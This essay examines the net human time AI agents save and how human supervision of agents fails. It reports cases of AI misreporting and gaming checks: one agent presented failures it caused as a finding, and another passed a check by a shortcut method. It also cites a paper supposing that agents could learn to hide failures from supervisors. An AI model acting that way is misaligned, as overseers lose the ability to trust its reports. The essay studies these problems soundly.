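| Escalated cases (N·e·t_e) | 20% of cases, 18 minutes each | 3,600 |
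| Cleanup (N·c·t_c) | 2% of cases, 60 minutes each | 1,200 |
| Net human time (H) | | 6,400 |

The agent finishes 80% of the cases but saves only 36% of the human time. Escalated cases account for more than half of the remaining human time. They take 18 minutes instead of 10 because agents tend to finish the easy cases, and because the person who takes over has to find out what the agent already did. If the agent escalated 40% of cases, human time would be 10,000 minutes and the company would save nothing.

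The time saved also depends on volume. With only 100 cases a month, upkeep would still take 600 minutes, and people would spend a total of 1,180 minutes on work that used to take 1,000. This company needs about 143 cases a month to break even on time.

The calculated saving depends on what the company counts. An on-call engineer's waiting time belongs in F, and the time customers spend getting a wrong refund corrected belongs in t_c. An error that nobody finds adds nothing to H, so the comparison is fair only if the finished work is as good as before.

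### What better agents change

A better agent escalates fewer cases, but the time people spend on escalations often falls by a smaller proportion. Suppose half of the 200 escalated cases take 9 minutes each and the other half take 27. If a new model can finish the shorter ones, e falls from 20% to 10%, but t_e rises from 18 minutes to 27. Escalations then take 2,700 minutes instead of 3,600, a drop of only a quarter even though their number has halved. The agent can also lower t_e by handing over useful work, such as a correct diagnosis of an outage.

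Cutting review time can increase cleanup time. The company could save 500 minutes by cutting m to 30 seconds, but eight or nine extra cleanups a month would use up that saving. People can safely review less if the agent has become more reliable, but if they have only become used to approving its work, they will spend the time later on cleanup. The average cleanup may also get longer as agents improve, because the remaining errors will be hard to spot.

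Upkeep won't necessarily fall at all, since agents that supervise other agents need upkeep too.

People also give better agents harder work. OpenAI found that in May 2026 more than 70% of users of its coding agent Codex asked it to do a task that would take a person over an hour, and that users had moved toward longer tasks as the agent improved. Harder tasks can keep the escalation rate high even though each finished task saves more time. The number of cases may grow as well. In the example, each additional case takes 5.8 minutes of human time, so at about 1,620 cases a month people would be working 10,000 minutes again, even though each case would need less human time than before.

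### More code but few more releases

A large saving on one step can shrink by the time a product is finished. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used GitHub activity and AI-use records from more than 100,000 developers to compare changes in output between developers who adopted AI tools and similar developers. Autocomplete tools raised the number of commits by 40%. The total increase reached 140% with interactive coding agents and 180% with autonomous ones. But developers started only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases, according to MIT Sloan's summary.

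If the developers worked the same hours as before, the time per commit fell by about 64% (1 − 1/2.8) and the time per release by about 23% (1 − 1/1.3). Counting only commits would therefore overstate the saving almost threefold.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to weak links. A release needs several steps, and the ones that depend on people delay the rest. Review could be one of them, since the load per reviewer roughly doubled at the firm that ordered its engineers to double their output. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. At zero, a team would need both in fixed proportions.

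In a standard production model with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, if AI effort A and human effort L start at 1 and have equal weight, output is (½A⁻³ + ½L⁻³)^(−1/3). Raising A to 2.8 while L stays at 1 increases output by 24%. Even unlimited AI effort would increase it by only 26%. The equal weights are an assumption, but the model illustrates how a large increase in coding could produce a small increase in finished software.

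Releases are a rough measure of output, because a team that publishes once a month may put more into each release. Developers also chose when to adopt the tools, so the comparison may not isolate the tools' effect. Across four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total usage. The new apps may still be valuable, since people have limited time to spend on apps, but there is no evidence here that the extra software has met a large unmet demand.

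### Timing developers with and without AI

Experiments can measure time directly. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in which experienced open-source developers submitted tasks from their own projects. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Today's agents are far more capable than the tools in that trial, so the slowdown is mostly of historical interest. The trial still gives reason for caution about self-reports, because the developers substantially overestimated how much AI would speed them up.

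In August 2025, METR began a follow-up with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had been in the original trial (interval: 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time for the 47 new developers (interval: 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made people less willing to take part.

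The developers also had trouble recording their time, because they often did something else while an agent worked. Suppose a developer delegates a task and merges the result an hour later, after spending 15 minutes on it and 45 minutes on another task. If she records an hour, she overstates the human time fourfold, but if she records 15 minutes, she leaves out any time she lost on the other task by switching.

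METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) counts only active human time. METR gave each participant eight active hours to speed up a program that trains an AI model, and randomly assigned them Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, or 45% less time. This is good evidence that better models can save more human time on the same task. However, the study was a pilot with one task, and participants could tell immediately from the program's running time whether a change had worked. Savings should be smaller where people have to spend longer checking the result. The pilot also didn't measure how much time either model saves compared with working without AI.

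### Botsitting

Outside programming, most estimates of the time spent supervising AI come from surveys. For *The Work AI Index 2026* (2026), Glean, which sells AI software to companies, surveyed 6,000 full-time workers who do most of their work on a computer. It found that 87% of digital workers use AI, and they reported that it saves them 11 hours a week. They also reported spending 6.4 hours a week making AI usable, which Glean calls "botsitting". This includes giving AI context, checking its output, fixing its mistakes and switching between tools. Glean's press release on Business Wire puts botsitting at 37% of their time with AI, which implies about 17 hours of AI use a week.

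Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable* concludes that more than half of the time AI saves is spent on botsitting. That is correct only if the workers left botsitting out when they estimated their savings. Someone who says AI saved an hour on a report may be comparing the whole job, including the checking, with how long it used to take. In that case the 11 hours is already a net figure, and subtracting the 6.4 hours counts botsitting twice. If the workers' answers are accurate, the saving is between 4.6 and 11 hours a week.

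Even that range may be wrong, because METR's trial showed that people can misjudge how much time AI saves. Glean also has a commercial interest in the problem, and its survey covers all workplace AI, not only agents.

The 6.4 hours may also leave out work that falls to other people. In the same survey, 69% of AI users admitted shipping work they had not verified or could not confidently stand behind. The recipient may then have to check it, as the workslop survey found. A worker who skips review reports less botsitting and a larger saving, even if a colleague loses the same amount of time.

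Only 13% of workers told Glean that their organization was performing significantly better because of AI. This is weak evidence against time savings, because individual workers may not know how AI affects the whole company. People may also use the time they save on work of little value. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), respondents typically thought AI had made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of added value, possibly because they remembered the earlier trial.

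### How many tasks agents finish alone

OpenAI tracks how often agents complete the research tasks that its staff delegate, and published its latest estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026). The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the share of tasks that agents completed without help rose between March and October 2026, from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

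The formula can turn such rates into a rough estimate of the time saved. If we ignore upkeep and cleanup, and assume a person has to redo every failed task from scratch (t_e = t_0), delegating saves time when instructing and checking take a smaller share of t_0 than the share of tasks the agent finishes. For a three-hour task, instructing and checking had to take less than 41 minutes in March and less than 83 minutes in October. If they take 20 minutes, the saving rises from 12% to 35%. The saving nearly triples when the success rate doubles because the 20 minutes stay the same.

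The time saved depends heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). At those rates, delegating a three-hour monitoring task would save time on average even if the researcher spent two hours instructing the agent and checking its work. For a three-hour coding task, the researcher would have to spend less than 45 minutes.

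It is pessimistic to assume that people redo everything from scratch. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that in OpenAI's September data, more than half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. An agent that needs help can therefore still save most of the time if the intervention is short. However, OpenAI's researchers changed which tasks they delegated, so part of the improvement may come from choosing tasks better. Some of them also complained of "AI slop", which somebody has to sort through.

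By October, OpenAI's agents were running for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays (45.6 hours) per researcher per day. This suggests how little supervision each hour of agent work can receive, though it doesn't measure output. Giving each hour five minutes of human attention would take a researcher 3.8 hours a day.

The research group Epoch AI used a stricter standard, asking whether it would accept the work from an employee. In October, it gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best models met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong's November 2026 follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that newer models still didn't reach the employee standard on any task, though the best average had risen to 82%.

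Somebody still has to find and fix each mistake an agent makes (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026), so a score of 82% doesn't mean that people save 82% of the time. In one October task, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its test runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A person who missed the cause would have published a false result.

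Until the output is good enough to use, e stays at 100%, and better scores save time only by lowering t_e. Once an agent reliably meets the standard, e can drop quickly. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Human time on a task may therefore fall slowly for years and then very fast.

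The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent now completes 15.8% of the freelance projects in one test at least as well as a paid professional, up from 2.5% when the test began. The rate is still low enough that delegating a ten-hour project saves time on average only if instructing the agent and checking its work take less than about 95 minutes, assuming that failed attempts are useless.

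Some people already save far more. Epoch AI studied contributions to Codex's own code and found that on a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced work that would take an experienced developer over 24 hours without AI. If the contributor worked eight hours, they saved at least two-thirds of the time. But these estimates come from AI models and don't include the time colleagues spent on review or later repairs.

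### The argument for automating the rest

None of these results shows that people must keep doing the work agents now leave to them. In *The Last Human Gate*, Canale (2026) argues that companies can measure this work and gradually automate it. He considers the reviews of security, contracts, cost and similar matters that large companies require before they buy software or launch an application. He thinks the company needs a sound decision backed by evidence, but not necessarily a person to make the decision or gather the evidence.

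Canale's account of human labor is close to the formula above. It adds up the hours spent on exceptions, ordinary review, rework and upkeep, including hours worked by suppliers and other departments. In one of his examples, the 20% of cases that become exceptions used to take twice the average time, so they made up 40% of the work. If each now takes 50% longer, those cases alone take 60% of the hours originally spent on all cases.

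In a larger invented example, 140 full-time workers carry out nine kinds of review. Agents take over about 77% of the cases, but the remaining 23% accounted for 47% of the original work. Canale changes only how much human time the work around the agents takes:

| Time per exception | Review of other cases, as a share of the old average time per case | Rework per case | Monthly upkeep per kind of review | Workers needed |
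|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half as long as before | 10% | None | None | 44 |
| Same as before | 10% | None | 120 hours | 85 |
| Same as before | 10% | 30 minutes | 120 hours | 89 |
| 50% longer | 35% | 2 hours | 240 hours | 169 |

The agents handle the same cases in every row, but the company needs anywhere from 69% fewer workers to 21% more. A vendor's automation rate therefore can't show whether an agent saves labor.

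Canale tested whether software can do the reviews by having three AI models assess 300 fictional projects, each with five or six reviews. A review passed only if the decision, findings, required actions, evidence and authorization were all correct. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, passed 95% of reviews, but passed every review on only 77% of projects. The weakest passed 74% of reviews, and every review on 25% of projects. Gemini made the right decision in every review it failed, but presented the evidence incorrectly, such as by quoting correct values in the wrong order. Better software could fix many of those failures without a person.

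The test is less informative about human time, because Canale supplied the rules and facts in an organized form. An ordinary program with no language model passed every review. In a real company, people may have to find those facts, settle conflicting rules and keep both up to date. Canale shows why this work matters with two versions of a project. Their 26 Word documents contain identical text, but a supplier's status differs in a separate data file, which changes the correct decision from approval to rework. No person or model could get both decisions right from the Word documents alone, so even a smarter agent would need somebody to give it access to the file.

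Epoch's chart task and Anthropic's auto mode, which replaced most permission prompts, both support Canale's claim that companies can automate the remaining work bit by bit. Demirer and colleagues' low elasticity seems to count against this claim, but it applies to development in which people still control some steps. The bottleneck could disappear if agents take over those steps too.

He forecasts that by September 2033 these reviews will need at least 80% less human labor than in the year to September 2026, at comparable output and quality. None of the four rows in his table reaches 80%. Exceptions accounted for 47% of the original work, so to save that much, people would have to finish each one in less than 43% of the time it used to take, even if they spent no time on review, rework or upkeep.

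The same difficulty appears in the example of 1,000 cases. An 80% saving would leave 2,000 minutes of human work, of which upkeep and one minute of attention per case would take 1,600. Unless the company also automated some of the checking and upkeep, escalations and cleanup would have to shrink from 4,800 minutes to 400. Cuts this large are possible for some work, since Waymo's remote staff spend less than two minutes per ride, but the evidence from coding and research doesn't yet show them across a whole process.

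Canale's proposal to measure the remaining work is sound, but he hasn't measured any company's hours. His baseline year ended before he enrolled any companies, so anyone who wants to check the forecast will have to reconstruct that year's hours from old records. Companies that haven't yet deployed agents can avoid this problem by timing their cases first.

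## How human supervision fails

Supervision adds to net human time even when the supervisor catches no errors. Supervisors can miss errors because their attention lapses, they have too much to check, or they no longer know the work well enough. When an error gets through, the supervisor may take the blame for a failure that other people made likely.

### Inattention

Automation complacency is the tendency to check an automated system too little. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the evidence, found that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. Someone who writes a report while an agent processes refunds will mostly look at the report, because it makes no progress without her. According to *The supervision paradox*, a commentary on supervising AI, the review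 also found that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice did not overcome it. More hours with the same system are therefore unlikely to help, though other kinds of training might.

Supervisors who have nothing to do but watch can also struggle to stay attentive. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. Making supervisors keep a log does little to help, she wrote, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

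Errors also get harder to catch as they become rarer. Suppose a supervisor looks at 1,000 of an agent's decisions and suspects 80% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. If 100 decisions are wrong, she suspects 125, of which 80 are wrong. If only ten are wrong, she suspects about 58, of which eight are wrong. Following up a suspicion then wastes her time about six times out of seven, so she will probably start leaving some suspicions unchecked.

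A more reliable agent can still be safer overall. If the supervisor relaxes and catches only 40% of the errors, six of the ten get through, compared with 20 of the 100 before. Her complacency reduces the benefit of the better agent but doesn't eliminate it, unless the remaining errors are much more damaging.

Some errors are also well hidden. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too late to correct, and she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. An agent that can't open a file and guesses at the missing information hides its failure.

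The best evidence on agents is Anthropic's experiment, in which testers refused planted dangerous commands less often as a session went on. But Claude Code's users, who approved nearly every permission prompt, rejected the agent's plans much more often. People seem to stay alert when they expect their judgment to make a difference. Accountability may matter too. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites research in which people were especially likely to accept wrong outputs when they had little individual accountability. If accountability does matter, a shared queue in which anyone can approve the work is risky.

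### Overload

An attentive supervisor can still run out of time. Suppose a reviewer has six hours a day and spends 12 minutes on each of 30 changes. One change in 20 contains an error, and she catches 70% of the errors. Then agents raise the number of changes to 45 a day. She can cut each check to eight minutes and catch 55% of the errors, or she can keep spending 12 minutes on each and let the other 15 wait. The table shows the results after 20 working days.

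| | Changes checked | Changes still waiting | Errors let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 changes a day, 12 minutes each | 600 | 0 | 9 |
| 45 changes a day, 8 minutes each | 900 | 0 | 20 |
| 45 changes a day, 12 minutes each | 600 | 300 | 9 |

If she checks faster, the number of changes rises by half, but the number of errors that get through more than doubles, because there are more errors and she misses a larger share of them. If she checks carefully, she finishes the month ten working days behind. The catch rates are assumptions, but missed errors will grow faster than the number of changes whenever people catch a smaller share of errors in less time.

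Work arrives unevenly, so queues can become long even when a reviewer has enough time on average. In the standard model of a single queue, with random arrivals and job lengths that vary widely, the average wait is ρ/(1 − ρ) times the average job length, where ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy. If checks take 12 minutes on average, a change waits an average of 48 minutes when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, and nearly four hours when she is busy 95% of the time. A company that staffs supervision so that reviewers are never idle should therefore expect long delays.

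Managers notice a queue more easily than a shallow check, so they are likely to push for speed. At the firm that ordered its engineers to double their output, reviewers handled almost all of the extra load by approving work without comment. Waymo's remote staff could not do this during the San Francisco blackout because each car needed an answer, and the requests piled up.

Checking can also take more effort than the agent's user expects. *The supervision paradox* cites a January 2026 survey by Sonar, a company that sells code-checking software, in which 38% of developers said AI-generated work takes more effort to review than a colleague's. Only 48% said they always check AI output before they ship it. Bainbridge described an older experiment in which operators performed worse with a computer's help, because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

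Unlike inattention, overload has straightforward remedies. A company can add reviewers, delegate fewer tasks or automate some of the checks. Some evidence also suggests that people who allow enough time for checking do better. In Glean's survey, workers who reported gains in both productivity and quality spent 40% of their AI time on botsitting, compared with 33% for low achievers. These figures are self-reported, however, and better workers may simply check more.

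### Loss of skill

Bainbridge predicted that people who only watch a process would lose the skill to take it over. Testing whether this happens to people who supervise AI agents would take years, so many researchers have run short experiments on learning instead.

In a trial at Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*) gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. Half could ask an AI assistant that was able to write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

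The developers with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz and did not finish significantly faster. The score gap was widest on debugging, a skill supervisors need to work out why an agent's code fails. The developers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them more.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and found six ways of using the assistant:

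| How developers used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
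| Kept asking it to debug or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The groups are tiny, and the developers chose their own approach, so the table can't show that the approach caused the scores. It does suggest that people can delegate and still learn if they take the time to understand the result. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than chatbots do, because users spend less time thinking about what to ask, but their trial tested only a chatbot.

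Other research also suggests that relying on AI can hinder learning. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) had people solve logic puzzles alone, then with optional AI help, then alone again. People asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower skill growth among most users, but not among those on the rosters of two elite programming contests. The study is observational, so it can't show that AI caused the slower growth, but it covers years rather than an hour. Its results suggest that the effect depends on whether people use AI to practice or to avoid practicing.

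It is more doubtful that experienced people lose skills they already have. The most discussed evidence comes from four Polish centers that introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that 19 experienced doctors found adenomas, a type of growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the procedures they did without AI before its introduction and 22.4% in the three months after. However, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarizes criticisms that the patients differed between the two periods in ways that affect detection, and that the number of adenomas found per procedure did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

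A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. The experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3% of procedures before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped. These results are consistent with a modest decline, but probably not with one as large as the Polish study reported. AI had not helped these doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it much. The doctors in both countries also kept doing colonoscopies themselves, which gave them more practice than someone who only supervises an agent gets.

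Cancer specialists who check AI-drafted radiation plans are closer to supervisors. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) studied 42 professionals at one hospital system during their first year with such a tool. Planning became 15% faster, but after a few months staff began to raise concerns. "My intuition is rusting," said one specialist, who also admitted approving plans too quickly. The study shows that experienced people can feel their judgment slipping, but its evidence is mostly their own reports rather than tests of how well they plan without AI.

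*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why better evidence is scarce. Experiments that measure learning are smaller than real deployments, and usage records from those deployments don't show what people learned. For now, short trials are more informative about newcomers than about veterans. A junior developer who learns little from each delegated task will know less after five years unless she learns some other way. A veteran already has the knowledge, and the trials don't measure how fast it fades. The shortage of capable supervisors may therefore become serious only when today's experts retire.

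### Misplaced blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how the nearest human operator can take the blame when an automated system fails, even if they had limited control over it. This protects the technology and the company behind it. The name comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

In March 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to brake if the software failed, but she had been looking at her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. The board gave Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate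 risk assessment, poor oversight of safety drivers and failure to guard against their complacency as contributing factors. Uber had earlier cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, and she was the only one to face criminal punishment. She bore some blame because she could have braked, but Uber had assigned one person to watch for long, uneventful stretches, when lapses of attention are predictable.

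Supervisors can be blamed for harm involving AI agents. The workers Lee interviewed had to answer for decisions they could not change, and Amazon attributed the Kiro outage to user error. A fair judgment of supervisors depends on whether they had the power, information, self-control and motivation to prevent the harm.

People can also shift blame onto the AI. According to *The supervision paradox*, 40% of the workers in Glean's survey blame the AI when AI-assisted work fails, while 29% accept the mistake as their own. Someone who ships a report without reading it and then blames the agent has avoided responsibility for something she controlled. This may be more common in ordinary office work than the moral crumple zone, although workers who blame the AI in a survey won't necessarily persuade their employers.

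### Whether agents wear down their supervisors

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising agents damages the abilities it requires. An agent's user has to pursue her own goal while judging whether each step is safe. She approves so many requests that she stops reading them closely. Because the agent also does most of the reasoning, she gets less practice at weighing evidence and becomes worse at judging later requests.

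They add that training could make this worse. Developers often train models on human feedback and judge agents partly by how users respond. If tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training may favor agents that write such summaries, and users will then check even less. An agent that can predict what its supervisor won't inspect could also hide its failures in that part of the work.

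This is a position paper with no new experiment, but the research it reviews shows that people often check AI output badly. For example, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Mitchell and colleagues infer that supervising agents causes a lasting decline in ability, largely from research on chatbots, medical AI and older automation. The training loop is a possibility, which they support by analogy with evidence that users prefer chatbots that flatter them.

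They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas someone using an agent has to authorize actions while it carries out a long plan. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt. Anthropic's experienced users, who approve fewer actions individually and interrupt more often, may already be adapting.

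Another objection is that better-aligned agents will need less oversight. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this assumes advances nobody has demonstrated. Their reply is reasonable for oversight as a whole, but software already does some oversight tasks better than people. Anthropic's automatic check, for example, stopped far more of the planted commands than the testers did.

Their remedies cover both software and management. An interface can make supervisors record their own decision before they see the agent's, or prompt them at critical moments to say what evidence would change their mind. It can also group related actions for review and automate routine checks. Employers can drop output targets that discourage careful checking, and make sure reviewers don't benefit from approving the work. They can also schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks and have them regularly do the work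 without AI. Bainbridge proposed something similar in 1983, which was to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift.

Mitchell and colleagues also want companies to measure how well supervision works. Review times that fall while approval rates stay the same could be a warning sign, and companies can plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which employers could misuse to judge performance. Planted errors may have another drawback. Bainbridge thought it was a mistake to raise a system's failure rate artificially, because operators would stop trusting the system. Telling reviewers about each planted error soon afterwards might reduce this problem.

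Most of these measures take time. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases a month, spending two minutes on each case instead of one would reduce the time saved from 36% to 26%. The extra minute could still be worthwhile if it prevented enough cleanup, but Mitchell and colleagues don't test how well these measures work together.

### Where workplace risks cluster

La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026), in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, mapped what could go wrong when agents do or assist with particular tasks. They took 2,078 computer-based tasks from a US government database of occupations and used GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, to generate up to five possible risks for each, which produced 8,356 scenarios. Forty-five workers rated the plausibility of 450 scenarios from their own occupations, giving an average score of 4.03 out of 5. The researchers then added 233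 real incidents and documented agent failures, and sorted everything into 15 categories.

Erroneous actions, such as misreading data or giving bad advice, account for 30.6% of the generated scenarios. The erosion of workers' abilities accounts for another 21.3%, and in most of those scenarios people stop questioning or checking what the agent produces.

In about 70% of the scenarios with erroneous actions, and 97% of those with eroded abilities, the agent assists a worker rather than replacing one. Scenarios in which the agent works alone more often involve financial losses or disrupted operations. Keeping a person involved may therefore change the kind of risk as well as reduce it.

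La Malfa and colleagues warn that these shares describe their collection of scenarios, not how often such problems happen at work. The model's training data probably also included a great deal about overreliance on automation, so its scenarios are not independent confirmation of Bainbridge's argument. The taxonomy is more useful as a checklist to remind companies to look for slow changes in how people work, which incident databases tend to miss.

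### How one failure leads to another

The reviewer who cut her checks to eight minutes shows how these problems can combine. She used to find 3.5 errors in every 100 changes and now finds 2.75. The agent makes as many errors as before, but to her manager it seems to make about a fifth fewer, so the manager sends her more changes. She has also begun to trust the agent more, so she reads less carefully even when she has time.

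As she skims more code, she understands less of the system, a cycle that developers described in the discussions Agarwal and colleagues analyzed. If a proper check now takes her 15 minutes instead of 12, she can do 24 in her six hours each day instead of 30, so she falls further behind even if the number of changes stays the same.

Eventually a serious error gets through. If the company blames the reviewer, she may start checking every change defensively, which lengthens the queue, and her colleagues may be reluctant to report their own near misses. If the company replaces her, the new reviewer has the same workload and knows the code less well.

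A manager who knew the true error rate could prevent this by reducing the load or adding a second reviewer. But the reviewer's own figures can't be used to find that rate, because they look better as her checking gets worse. The company would have to count the errors that turn up after release, or have someone carefully recheck a random sample of the changes she approved.

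## What oversight designs and laws provide for

People can catch an agent's errors only if the software and the job make it possible. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer for the research institute Data & Society, list four things that a person who oversees an agent needs:

- Knowledge: an adequate understanding of what the agent can do, where it tends to fail and how its controls work.
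- Observation: a view of the agent's steps, assumptions and tool use, as well as its final output, in a form the person can interpret.
- Control: ways to limit the agent, such as closing off some data or requiring confirmation for certain actions.
- Timely intervention: the ability to pause, redirect, undo or shut down the agent before its errors compound.

A pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell what the agent has done, so intervention depends on the other parts of oversight. In the systems Passi and Singh observed, builders put most of their effort into intervention and sometimes control. They neglected knowledge and observation, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of the agent's work.

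### One fly for the whole group

Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where biologists and computer scientists test how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex do ordinary lab tasks. The team writes a repeatable task, runs agents on it under fixed conditions, and examines the results and logs.

In one task, the agent had to use videos of fruit flies to compare how fast they moved with an LED on and off. The laboratory's method is to calculate averages for each fly and then average those across the group. The agent instead used a single fly to represent all of them. Its answer still passed because that fly's speeds happened to be close enough to the group's average to fall within the allowed margin. The team found this out only when they went through the agent's steps.

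In a hypothetical example, five flies move at 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16 millimeters per second, so their average speed is 10. An agent that looks only at the third fly gets the right answer, but any other fly would have given an error of at least 30%. The agent would pass a check of the answer alone, with no warning that the same method could fail on the next set of videos.

A good display can make such checks quicker. In another task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. Ryo, the lead researcher, looked at a plot of the left and right front legs, which should move in opposite phase when a fly walks. If they don't, something has gone wrong. But the plot can look plausible even when every label is off by one video frame, so the person checking has to know to look for that error. It happens if an agent moves data between Python, which counts from zero,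 and MATLAB, which counts from one.

Keeping a complete record doesn't solve the problem either, because reading it takes time. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five cooperating agents had to find which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. Asking an agent to explain itself is quicker, but its explanation may be incomplete or wrong.

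This evidence comes from one laboratory, where people had time set aside to study what the agents did. Science also has unusually strict standards for method, whereas a developer who asks for a button may care only that it works. The fly case still applies to office work whenever an agent repeats a task on new data, because an agent that calculates one refund correctly by a bad method will get others wrong.

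### Who does the work, and on what terms

Passi and Singh want employers to specify who may halt an agent, revoke its credentials, demand a rerun or contest its output. They also want employers to provide time, training and staff for this work instead of adding it to a full workload. This suggests a second test for any design, which is whether it specifies who does the work and what time, training, authority and pay they get.

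Pay is easy to forget. Taobao's workers, for example, earned nothing extra for rescuing a difficult chat.

Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, draws on older research on work design, which holds that a good task includes preparation, planning, execution and control. He warns against leaving people only marginal tasks. A job that consists entirely of approving an agent's requests includes some of the control but no preparation, planning or execution.

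A design can pass one test and fail the other. A good dashboard is little use if nobody has time to look at it, and a well-paid, full-time reviewer who sees only a list of completed tasks can't tell how the agent completed them.

### Prompts, audits and thresholds

An approval prompt makes the agent wait, so the person can intervene before any harm occurs. But it usually shows one action without the reasoning that led to it, and it leaves the review to whoever started the agent, with no time set aside for it. Claude Code's users rejected plans much more often than permission prompts, perhaps partly because a plan shows the goal and the approach together, which gives people more to judge.

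Giving the agent detailed instructions in advance can reduce how much it needs to ask, but writing them also takes someone who knows the method. The biology team argued about how much of the method to include in a prompt. A sparse prompt left the agent to make its own assumptions. A full one supplied intermediate steps and helper functions, and the team's supervisor worried that it would "smuggle a solution" into the test, though this would not be a problem for an employer. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the sparse prompt, while the full one cost more to run.

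Sampled audits are easier to staff. If an agent closes 10,000 cases a month and auditors spend 15 minutes on each of 200, the company can schedule the 50 hours of work. The auditors can also examine the agent's method, which is how the biology team found the fly error. However, they see only 2% of the cases. If 1% of cases are wrong, the sample will contain two of the 100 errors on average, and there is a 13% chance that it will contain none (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). A clean audit is therefore weak evidence that the agent is reliable. Audits are better for estimating an error rate and finding recurring faults than for protecting any particular customer.

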